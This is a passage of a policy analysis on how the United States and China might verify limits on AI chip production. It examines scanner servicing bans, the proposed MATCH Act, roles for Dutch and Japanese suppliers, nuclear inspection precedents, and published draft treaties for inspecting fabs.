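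CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute want a ban, and ASML earns money from the work a ban would stop, so all three have an interest in the answer. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* is useful because it raises concerns about the costs of a ban but still predicts that one would reduce output. It warns that a sudden cutoff would degrade production at the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC and push up memory prices.

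Both predictions could be right, since a fab can keep every scanner running and still make fewer chips. Suppose that poorer maintenance cut utilisation from 70 to 60 percent and the yield of AI processors from 20 to 15 percent. Output would fall by 36 percent:

(60 / 70) × (15 / 20) ≈ 0.64

These inputs are invented. The effect on inspection is easier to predict, because ASML would stop collecting service records as soon as its engineers left, however well the machines ran afterwards. A ban on servicing could therefore reduce China's output while making any later agreement harder to verify.

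The Netherlands has considered tighter restrictions on servicing than it has imposed. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let some of ASML's servicing licences expire at the end of 2024. ChinaTalk's later account suggests that the government did not end servicing altogether.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would take much of this decision away from the Dutch and Japanese governments. The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers chipmaking equipment and its components. According to Freifeld of Reuters, members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026. They scaled it back within two weeks but kept a ban on selling ASML's immersion machines anywhere in China.

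The bill would give allies a deadline to match American controls. Hamamoto, who runs a Japanese technology company, says the deadline is 240 days in the House version and 150 in the Senate's. If the allies did not comply, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. It could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. The American Enterprise Institute notes that ASML's light sources from Cymer, its Californian subsidiary, are one reason the rule could reach Dutch scanners.

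The bill would also affect machines that China already has. In May, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might need a licence to maintain scanners for certain customers, and that officials would normally refuse it (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

By July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's text would go into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposal was still not law on 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered it too broad. He thought it might miss the defence bill and slip into the next year, though he expected enough support to continue restricting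 chip technology.

The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill. In June, Sjoerdsma lobbied against it in Washington, where he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and called it "exceptional" to take such concerns to Congress (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). In November, the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament backed the government a week later (快科技, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then promised to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026), and Sjoerdsma planned another trip to Washington for the second week of December.

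The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides export policy. In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, a June reply, Sjoerdsma (2026) says that the Netherlands shares its partners' security concerns but makes its own export policy. EU rules treat all countries alike and require officials to judge each application on its merits. A standing presumption against China would fit badly with both principles.

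Japan appears to have objected less publicly. It still allows servicing in China, although the Biden administration pressed it to limit this work. Tokyo has a commercial reason to resist the bill because several Japanese equipment makers earn more than 30 percent of their revenue in China, according to Hamamoto. But Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, which makes an open quarrel risky. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) describes Japanese and Dutch suppliers as reassessing their exposure to China. They may reduce their role there whether or not the bill passes.

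### Are the suppliers neutral enough?

The Netherlands and Japan are not neutral in the ordinary sense, because the Netherlands belongs to NATO and Japan has a defence treaty with the United States. In January 2023 the three countries reportedly agreed informally to restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, but they have never published the details.

China also cannot see what its suppliers tell Washington. After American officials suggested that an EUV machine had reached China, a member of the Dutch parliament asked whether they had shared any evidence. In his reply, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) confirmed that the Netherlands regularly exchanges export-control information with the United States but refused to say what it contains. He added that Dutch authorities make their own enforcement decisions and that he saw no reason for any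 at the time. His answer showed independence from the United States, but it would not reassure a Chinese official worried about leaks.

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, has made this worse. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of the company's major decisions, saying it feared Europe would lose technology and production. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order that November. Court papers showed that American officials had earlier told them Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape US restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether it would treat ASML's records the same way in a crisis.

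Japan's relations with China have deteriorated too. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force. The following June, China placed export controls on 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). In September Japan protested against Chinese measures that would limit its exports of a chemical used in chipmaking (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026). A Japanese company that reported a missing scanner might fear that China would add it to one of these lists.

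ASML faces a similar danger. Sjoerdsma's June reply describes a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the countries that passed them. China plans to list foreign organisations and people who help enforce such laws. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could break American rules by repairing a Chinese scanner or risk Chinese penalties by refusing.

The Netherlands and Japan have commercial reasons to favour China, but they are allied with the United States. China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales, so the company has a reason not to accuse its Chinese customers. The same incentive is weakening in Japan, where five large toolmakers' combined sales to China fell 12 percent in the year to March 2026. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, attributes the fall to competition from Chinese equipment.

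When the records concern American fabs, the two pressures, alliances and commercial interests, both give the suppliers reason to keep quiet about a missing machine. China's best argument against relying on Dutch and Japanese records therefore concerns the American fleet rather than its own.

Inspection bodies can work with members that are not impartial if both sides choose some of them. After the Korean War, the American-led command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to a commission supervising the armistice, while North Korea and China nominated communist Poland and Czechoslovakia. China could not do the same for scanners because no country friendly to it exports advanced ones, so it would need some way to check the suppliers' records itself.

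Delivery records are fairly easy to check. China knows what its own fabs bought and could use customs papers to dispute a false entry. In American fabs, Chinese inspectors could choose a few production areas at random, count every scanner there and compare the count with the makers' lists. Checking only the listed machines would miss any that a maker had left off.

### Would Washington accept records about its own fabs?

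Washington would probably trust ASML's list of machines in the United States but object to giving it to China. The list would show how many EUV machines Intel, TSMC and Samsung had there and when they arrived, which Chinese analysts could use to estimate each company's capacity and expansion plans. Information about machines used to make military chips would be even more sensitive.

The United States could ask for limits on what the record contains. ASML might report the number of machines at each site but omit their installed options, or give the serial numbers only to the joint commission. The same limits would have to apply to Chinese fabs. If American officials wanted to know which upgrades Chinese scanners had, they would have to allow the same disclosure about TSMC's scanners in Arizona.

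American officials have already doubted ASML's records, over the suspected EUV machine. If Washington rejected the company's records on China but expected Beijing to accept those on the United States, no agreement could use them. Washington and Beijing would need to agree in advance to treat the makers' lists as a starting point and to respond to a disputed entry with an inspection rather than another public accusation.

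### Inspectors in the centrifuge hall

The Netherlands and Japan have helped solve a similar problem before. Around 1980, six countries had centrifuge technology for enriching uranium: Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. Like Brazil later, they wanted inspectors to rule out weapons production without seeing the designs. The Dutch had particular reason to worry about leaks, because the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s.

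The six countries worked with the IAEA and Euratom on the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which finished in 1983. Some participants had hoped to keep inspectors out of the centrifuge halls. They settled on four to 12 unannounced visits a year at a plant of up to about 1 million separative work units. An operator had two hours to admit inspectors to the hall, which left time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rearrange the pipes to make uranium for weapons. ABACC later used the same two-hour limit in Brazil.

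The project worked partly because the people writing the rules knew which details would reveal a design. ASML and Nikon could provide this knowledge for scanners. They could say whether an inspector can read a lens's serial number without learning how the lens works, or how long a fab would need to disguise an upgrade. If inspections followed the centrifuge model, a fab might have enough time to cover its wafers and screens but too little to remove a scanner.

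All six countries also agreed to accept the same approach at their own plants, Britain and the United States voluntarily. Each country therefore had a reason to avoid rules that were too intrusive, while the inspectors pushed for rules that were strict enough. A scanner project could put China in the same position by including its engineers from the start. Beijing would be more likely to accept rules that SMEE had helped to draft than rules drafted at ASML's headquarters.

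The comparison is limited because the six countries were friendly, China was not among them, and they were protecting secrets mainly from outsiders. A scanner project would bring together American and Chinese experts, who would most want to keep their secrets from each other.

### Urenco's sealed machines in New Mexico

The United States already relies on foreign machines that their American operator is not allowed to open. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company with British, Dutch and German owners, has run a plant in New Mexico since 2010. A related European company supplies the centrifuges as sealed units. Plant staff can run them without access to the secret design, an arrangement known as a black box.

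The governments needed a treaty to do this. In 1992 Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States agreed on how to protect the technology and promised to use the plant only for peaceful purposes. American regulators still license and inspect the plant. The case shows that the United States can accept a supplier's continuing control over equipment on American soil when the rules are clear.

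A sealed exposure counter in each scanner could work similarly. The United States and China would both want to examine the design first, since a sealed counter from a foreign company could also record secrets or shut the scanner down. Each country could dismantle several counters chosen at random from a production batch and let inspectors install the rest.

Because of the peaceful-use conditions on Urenco's plant, the US Department of Energy has sought American-designed enrichment technology for its military needs. Washington might similarly accept Dutch counters at TSMC's Arizona fab but refuse them on a line making chips for weapons. China has not agreed to anything like the 1992 treaty for scanners, although it did accept Russia's part in inspecting its Russian-supplied centrifuge plants. Beijing probably trusted Russia more than it would trust an American ally.

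### Four possible roles

The Netherlands and Japan could play several roles, which carry different amounts of responsibility. Neither government has offered to play any of them, and the objections below are inferences from their interests.

| Role | What it needs in law | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of records | Consent from fabs, and authority to release data | China would learn how many EUV machines each site has | American allies would control the evidence |
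| Technical adviser to inspectors | Licences to share technical knowledge, and secrecy rules for staff | Chinese inspectors could learn about EUV | Advisers could tell Washington about Chinese machines |
| Guarantor of parts and servicing | Long-term licences, and an American promise not to override them | China's fleet would keep running | The suppliers could break the guarantee in a crisis |
| Full treaty party | Approval by both parliaments, and probably an EU role | Allies would gain a say over inspections of American fabs | China would face three allied governments |

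Supplying records would be the easiest role to arrange. It requires the least trust because each country can check part of what the makers report. The makers might object that customers would share less with them, so the agreement should apply to every supplier equally. If only ASML had to report, a fab could buy from a company that did not.

Advising inspectors requires more trust, because an expert might have to judge whether a fab has modified a scanner, and that judgement could start a diplomatic crisis. The joint commission could reduce the risk by asking one ASML expert and one Chinese expert to examine the machine separately and publish any disagreement. Export-control law would also apply, since explaining how to recognise an upgraded lens could teach someone how to make the upgrade. Before any training began, the Netherlands and Japan would need to agree on what their experts may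 teach.

A guarantor would promise to maintain registered scanners as long as their owners complied. Fabs would then have a practical reason to register their scanners, because unregistered ones would get no official parts or repairs. This incentive would weaken as third-party engineers got better at servicing the machines. The promise would also be hard to fit into EU law. If officials must judge each licence on its merits, they cannot easily promise in advance to approve ten years of spare parts. They would need a way to stop deliveries if a fab broke the agreement.

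The Dutch and Japanese governments could not make this guarantee alone. Some of ASML's parts come from the United States, and the MATCH Act would let the US government block servicing that the Dutch government had approved. China would have little reason to rely on a Dutch promise unless the United States had agreed in writing to respect it.

Full membership would put the most obligations on the supplier states. They might have to open ASML's factory in Veldhoven and Nikon's plants in Japan to inspectors, who would count outgoing scanners. This would be the best way to keep the records complete, but Dutch and Japanese companies would be inspected because of a rivalry between two other countries. The EU might also insist on taking part, because it has authority over much of its members' trade policy. Germany would have a claim to join as the home of Zeiss.

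A separate agreement with narrower duties would avoid some of these problems. The Netherlands accepted Soviet missile inspectors under such an agreement in 1987, without joining the INF Treaty. A similar agreement for scanners could require the Netherlands and Japan to preserve records, answer questions about listed machines and provide experts on request. They would have no vote on whether the United States or China had broken the main agreement, which should make the arrangement easier for all four governments to accept.

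## How do published proposals fall on each side, and what exchange could balance them?

Researchers have drafted agreements that would send inspectors into chip factories, or fabs. The most detailed come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its proposals concentrate on chips and data centres, and their rules for fabs mostly treat the United States and China alike. Because the two countries' lithography fleets are so different, these rules would favour one country or the other, sometimes in ways MIRI may not have intended.

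### Inspecting fabs

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as high and estimate that preparation would take less than a year. Inspectors would use cameras, stock audits and staff interviews to check that a fab has the capacity its owner claims and isn't making or shipping unauthorised chips. They rate the feasibility of tracking the industry's inputs, from raw materials to EUV machines, as medium and estimate one to three years of preparation.

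Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate fab inspections lower, at medium readiness, meaning they would take significant effort to implement. Scher worked on both papers and the two scales differ, so this is hardly a dispute between experts. The later paper also suggests demanding tasks for inspectors, such as enforcing a limit on chip output or allowing only authorised designs, and counting scanners should be easier than either.

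Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical components such as EUV machines could prevent secret chip production for years, depending on whether other ways of making the chips become viable. One already is in China, where SMIC makes AI processors with immersion machines. An agreement that tracked only EUV machines would cover the most advanced American fabs but nothing in China except perhaps the Shenzhen prototype. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, from March 2026, still describes the chip supply chain as highly bottlenecked, a description that fits Nvidia's suppliers better than Huawei's.

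*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) pays less attention to fabs and proposes no rule for lithography machines. It proposes using security features in AI chips, sensors attached to them, and the people who work with them to check how countries use the chips. Fabs matter mainly because tracking begins there, with inspectors following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips from an undeclared fab would never be tracked, though staff might reveal the fab. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told the researchers that changing the design on a mask normally takes several layers of approval, so many employees would know about it.

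*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the US and China place auditors in each other's chip factories. Both countries would have the same right to inspect, but Chinese auditors would see more advanced processes than American auditors would.

Closing fabs would avoid this problem, because no inspector would have to see a production process. Barnett and colleagues give verified shutdowns a high readiness rating because rivals could confirm them from satellite images and electricity use. Under one plan they describe, a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips, the American side would lose far more output than the Chinese side, most of it in Taiwan. The closed fabs would still contain their scanners, so either country could restart production if the moratorium collapsed.

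### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and sets out a full treaty. It would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power and put a technical body in charge of tracking AI chips. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee that body. The council would decide everything by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

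When two members disagree under such a rule, nothing gets approved. The treaty's default outcome then applies, and which country that helps varies by article.

The council would have to approve every sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips, including transfers inside one country. China could therefore block an ASML delivery to TSMC's Arizona fab, and the United States could block Aishengna from delivering a scanner to SMIC. This is the draft's most direct control on Chinese machine makers. But a company that builds scanners for its own fabs, as Substrate plans to do, might never transfer one and so never need approval.

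If each country vetoed the other's deliveries, both fleets would stop growing, and the United States would keep its EUV machines while China still had none. Under the growth assumed earlier, China would have 200 fewer home-built immersion machines at the end of 2030. It would lose only about a tenth of its immersion capacity, but it would have no way to end its dependence on ASML.

The draft also restricts research that advances AI chip fabrication. The technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. A ban could stop the Shenzhen prototype and improvements to Aishengna's scanner, along with work at xLight and Substrate and on Intel's next manufacturing process. ASML would also have to stop such research if the Netherlands joined. The restriction would apply equally to everyone, but it would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

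Challenge inspections have the opposite bias. The council must approve each one, so a country could veto every inspection of its own secret plant. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Without vetoes, their limit of 20 challenges a year in each country would be generous. With the invented odds used earlier, 20 challenges would have an 88 percent chance of exposing a secret plant in the more secretive country and over 99 percent in the more open one.

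Negotiators could fix this by letting a challenge proceed unless both countries objected. The annual limit would still restrain abuse. The draft's other terms suit scanners. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, which is too little time to remove a row of scanners, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

China would probably open more sites on its own soil than the United States would, because the draft covers memory, processors, testing, packaging and assembly, and American companies rely on Taiwan and South Korea for much of this work.

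| Rule | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Fab inspections or resident auditors | Fewer sites, but more advanced processes exposed | More sites, mostly with machines Americans know |
| Tracking of EUV machines only | Covers the leading fabs | Covers almost nothing |
| Joint approval of equipment transfers | China can block ASML deliveries | The US can block imports and home-built machines |
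| Limits on fabrication research | Keeps its lead but gives up new processes | Stays behind and gives up its own EUV |
| Challenges that need joint approval | Can veto, but has less to hide behind the veto | Can veto, and outsiders have fewer other sources |
| Closure of AI chip fabs | Larger loss of output, mostly abroad | Smaller loss, though the same fabs may make phone chips |

Scher and colleagues propose no rule to adjust for unequal fleets. They would let the council cap annual AI chip production but don't propose how to divide the total. An equal cap would cut production of American-designed chips much more deeply, while a cap in proportion to current output would make China's disadvantage permanent.

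### Leaving the agreement

A country's willingness to keep an agreement depends partly on what it could do after leaving. Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They do not say whether the United States or China would keep its veto during its notice period.

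If a departing country obeyed the draft, China would probably lose more by leaving than the United States would. It would have to give up about 350 immersion machines, and ASML could not sell it replacements because the draft presumes that members will refuse to supply outsiders. The same presumption would apply to the United States, but the Netherlands and Taiwan seem very unlikely to refuse their most important ally for long.

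A government that believed its vital interests were at stake would be more likely to keep its machines and expel the inspectors. The United States would then still have EUV fabs and, most likely, ASML's support. China would still have its immersion fleet but might lose servicing. It could still produce a lot before the machines deteriorated. On the conservative assumptions used earlier, about 11 imported scanners could print the wafers for Huawei's 2026 target in 12 months.

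The United States could leave the agreement more easily than China today, but this could change. American companies do not build production scanners, so an independent American fleet would take many years. China is already trying to build its own, and if it had good immersion machines by the mid-2030s, as the AI Futures Project expects, it could leave without worrying about Dutch parts. Washington might therefore consider the agreement much less safe in 2037 than in 2027, even if China had obeyed every rule.

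Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including kill switches that would let each country shut down the other's data centres. Switches in scanners would give each country more to lose by withdrawing, but neither government seems likely to accept them, because they would also let one country shut down the other's phone and car industries during an unrelated crisis.

### Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea

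Because Nvidia can order from TSMC in Taiwan, an agreement that limited AI chips would have to reach beyond American soil.

Scher and colleagues look to nuclear inspections for a solution. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China joined the IAEA in 1984, and the inspections have continued since. The arrangement is a useful precedent because it lets an international body inspect Taiwanese plants without settling Taiwan's status.

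Two other parts of the draft would make the arrangement harder to copy. First, the technical body must give Washington and Beijing all the information it receives, unfiltered. Taiwan would effectively send details of its most valuable industry to a government that threatens to take the island by force. Second, AI chip production must stop wherever acceptable monitoring is not in place. If that rule covered Taiwan, China could veto the monitoring plan for TSMC and so halt most of the production behind American AI. The United States could do the same to SMIC, but it would have much more to lose if both countries used their vetoes.

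The technical body could instead give both governments only the number of AI chips each Taiwanese fab made and the names of the customers. Production could continue under temporary monitoring while the council argued about permanent rules.

South Korea poses fewer legal difficulties because it can sign a treaty itself. The draft would monitor production of the fast memory in AI accelerators, which would cover Samsung and SK Hynix, but it has no special terms for South Korea. A separate agreement on access could work, like those the United States made with European countries that hosted its missiles. Seoul would still have to worry about both the United States and China, since Samsung and SK Hynix also own fabs in China.

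Washington could also regulate the fabs' customers. It could promise that Nvidia, AMD and other American companies would order AI processors and memory only from fabs that accept inspection, and report every order. The United States has authority over these companies wherever their chips are made. Inspectors could compare the orders with the fabs' sales records, and Beijing would not have to sign a text that described Taiwanese fabs as American. The promise would not cover orders from companies in other countries, so it would work best alongside limits on the fabs.

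### An illustrative exchange

The exchange below is hypothetical, and neither government has proposed it. It combines registration, access and supplier support so that each country gets something it cannot easily obtain alone.

China would register every scanner, including those built in China, and give inspectors access to its machine makers and prototypes. The United States would open its EUV fabs, let ASML, Nikon and Canon release agreed data about their US machines, and apply the rule on inspected suppliers to American chip orders. The Netherlands and Japan would guarantee parts and servicing for declared machines in both countries. The guarantee would cover repairs but not upgrades, and would not require ASML to sell EUV machines to China.

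| | Gives | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| China | A full register; access to machine makers and prototypes | Reliable servicing; access to American EUV fabs; data on American orders abroad |
| United States | Access to EUV fabs; supplier data on its fleet; a promise not to block servicing of declared machines | A count of Chinese-built machines; early notice of Chinese EUV; regular evidence from service visits |
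| Netherlands and Japan | Records, parts and engineers | Continued Chinese sales; more control over their own export policy |

The parties could carry out the exchange in stages:

1. The United States, China and the suppliers submit their lists under seal on the same day.
2. Inspectors visit paired sites in the same week, such as an EUV fab in Arizona and a Shanghai fab with home-built scanners.
3. The servicing guarantee begins, initially for six months at a time.
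4. China opens its machine makers and then its prototypes, while the United States opens the rest of its EUV fabs and the suppliers lengthen the guarantee.

Scher and colleagues also favour gradual steps. In their hypothetical path, governments start with limited declarations, move on to confidential annual disclosures, and test verification methods before the full limits take effect. The illustrative exchange could start at that early stage because it does not depend on a ban on advanced AI.

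### Would guaranteed servicing weaken export controls?

Supporters of the MATCH Act want China's immersion fleet to deteriorate, and the exchange would keep it running. But a servicing ban might do little to reduce the supply of AI processors.

In the earlier example, poor maintenance cut a fab's output by 36 percent. If Huawei's target takes 11 well-maintained scanners, China could make up for that loss by using about 17. Even if output per scanner fell by 80 percent, China would need 55, or 16 percent of its imported immersion machines. If the government gave AI priority, phone and car chips would become scarcer before AI chips did.

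The need for memory chips weakens this reply. If a servicing cutoff reduced output at the memory maker CXMT, as CSIS expects, a ban could cut AI production even if SMIC had scanners to spare. The exchange would be worthwhile for Washington if it valued a register of Chinese machines and regular reports from ASML's engineers more than that cut in production.

A short guarantee would limit what the United States concedes. A six-month guarantee would match the usual interval between specialised maintenance visits, so a country that broke the agreement would soon miss a visit. China would want a longer guarantee before it opened its most sensitive sites.

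### Would limits on domestic machines keep China dependent?

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let Washington veto deliveries of Chinese scanners and could halt research to improve them. China would be promising to rely on foreign machines that foreign governments might later stop servicing, which any Chinese leader would find hard to defend.

The exchange requires China to register home-built machines but does not limit their number. If the two countries also wanted to cap capacity, they could cap the fleet's total and let China replace imported machines with its own. If a Chinese machine has a fifth of an ASML machine's capacity, as guessed earlier, China could add five of its own for every imported one it retired.

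By the end of 2030, China could then have 208 home-built machines and have retired about 40 of the 343 imported ones. Its total capacity would be the same as in 2026, but the share from imported machines would have fallen from more than 99 percent to about 88 percent. Inspectors would have to remeasure the Chinese machines as they improved, because if the output of each one doubled, two and a half could replace an ASML machine.

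American officials could object that even this helps China become independent and so makes it easier for China to leave. That is true, but China is building the machines anyway, and under the exchange inspectors would at least know how many there were.

### What if a supplier cut off one side?

The Netherlands would be unlikely to stop supplying the United States, so China would carry most of this risk. A new Dutch government, an American law or a crisis over Taiwan could end the guarantee at any time.

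Each country could keep a sealed reserve of spare parts and open it only if a supplier stopped deliveries even though the country had not been found in breach of the agreement. A year's supply would match the notice period in the draft treaty. For American EUV fabs, it would include about one spare collector mirror per machine. But a country that cheated and expelled the inspectors could also use the reserve to keep its scanners running for a year. A six-month reserve would halve both the protection and the danger. Spare parts can't replace ASML's engineers, so China would also want its own technicians trained in routine repairs.

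The parties would need to decide who can declare a violation. If both countries had to agree, a guilty one could veto the finding and keep its servicing. If one country's accusation were enough, the United States could end the guarantee whenever it liked. Under a better rule, an accusation would trigger an inspection within 24 hours, and the suppliers would stop work only if the host refused entry or the inspectors found an undeclared machine.

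### What each side would keep if the agreement failed

Neither country could take back what the other had learned. The US could use its knowledge sooner, because it could block a foreign part found in Chinese scanners within weeks, while China would need years to build a working machine from what it saw in an American EUV fab.

A promise not to use inspection data for export controls would be almost impossible to check, because American officials could always attribute a new restriction to other intelligence. Keeping inspectors from learning suppliers' names would be safer.

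Baker and colleagues suggest a way to do this for sensitive AI data. Both parties would help secure a computer that can receive a lot of information but release only a short result, such as whether the data complies with a rule. Inspectors could use a similar computer to compare lens numbers in Chinese scanners with ASML's list of missing lenses. It would report any matches and reveal nothing about the other parts. For secrets that people have to see, the paper cites a proposal from Harack and colleagues that would go as far as physically isolating volunteer inspectors. That might be practical for a few specialists examining a prototype, but not for every routine visit to a fab.

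China would also keep any extra life its scanners had gained from servicing. It might have built more machines of its own during the agreement, but it would probably have built them anyway, just as American fabs would have kept buying EUV machines. The losses that matter are therefore the servicing and the inspectors' knowledge.

Serial numbers and machine counts are fairly safe to trade first, because the suppliers already have most of this information and it goes out of date. Knowledge of a prototype's weak points could do lasting harm, so China would want to open its machine workshops last. The United States would want to see them before it agreed to more than six months of servicing.
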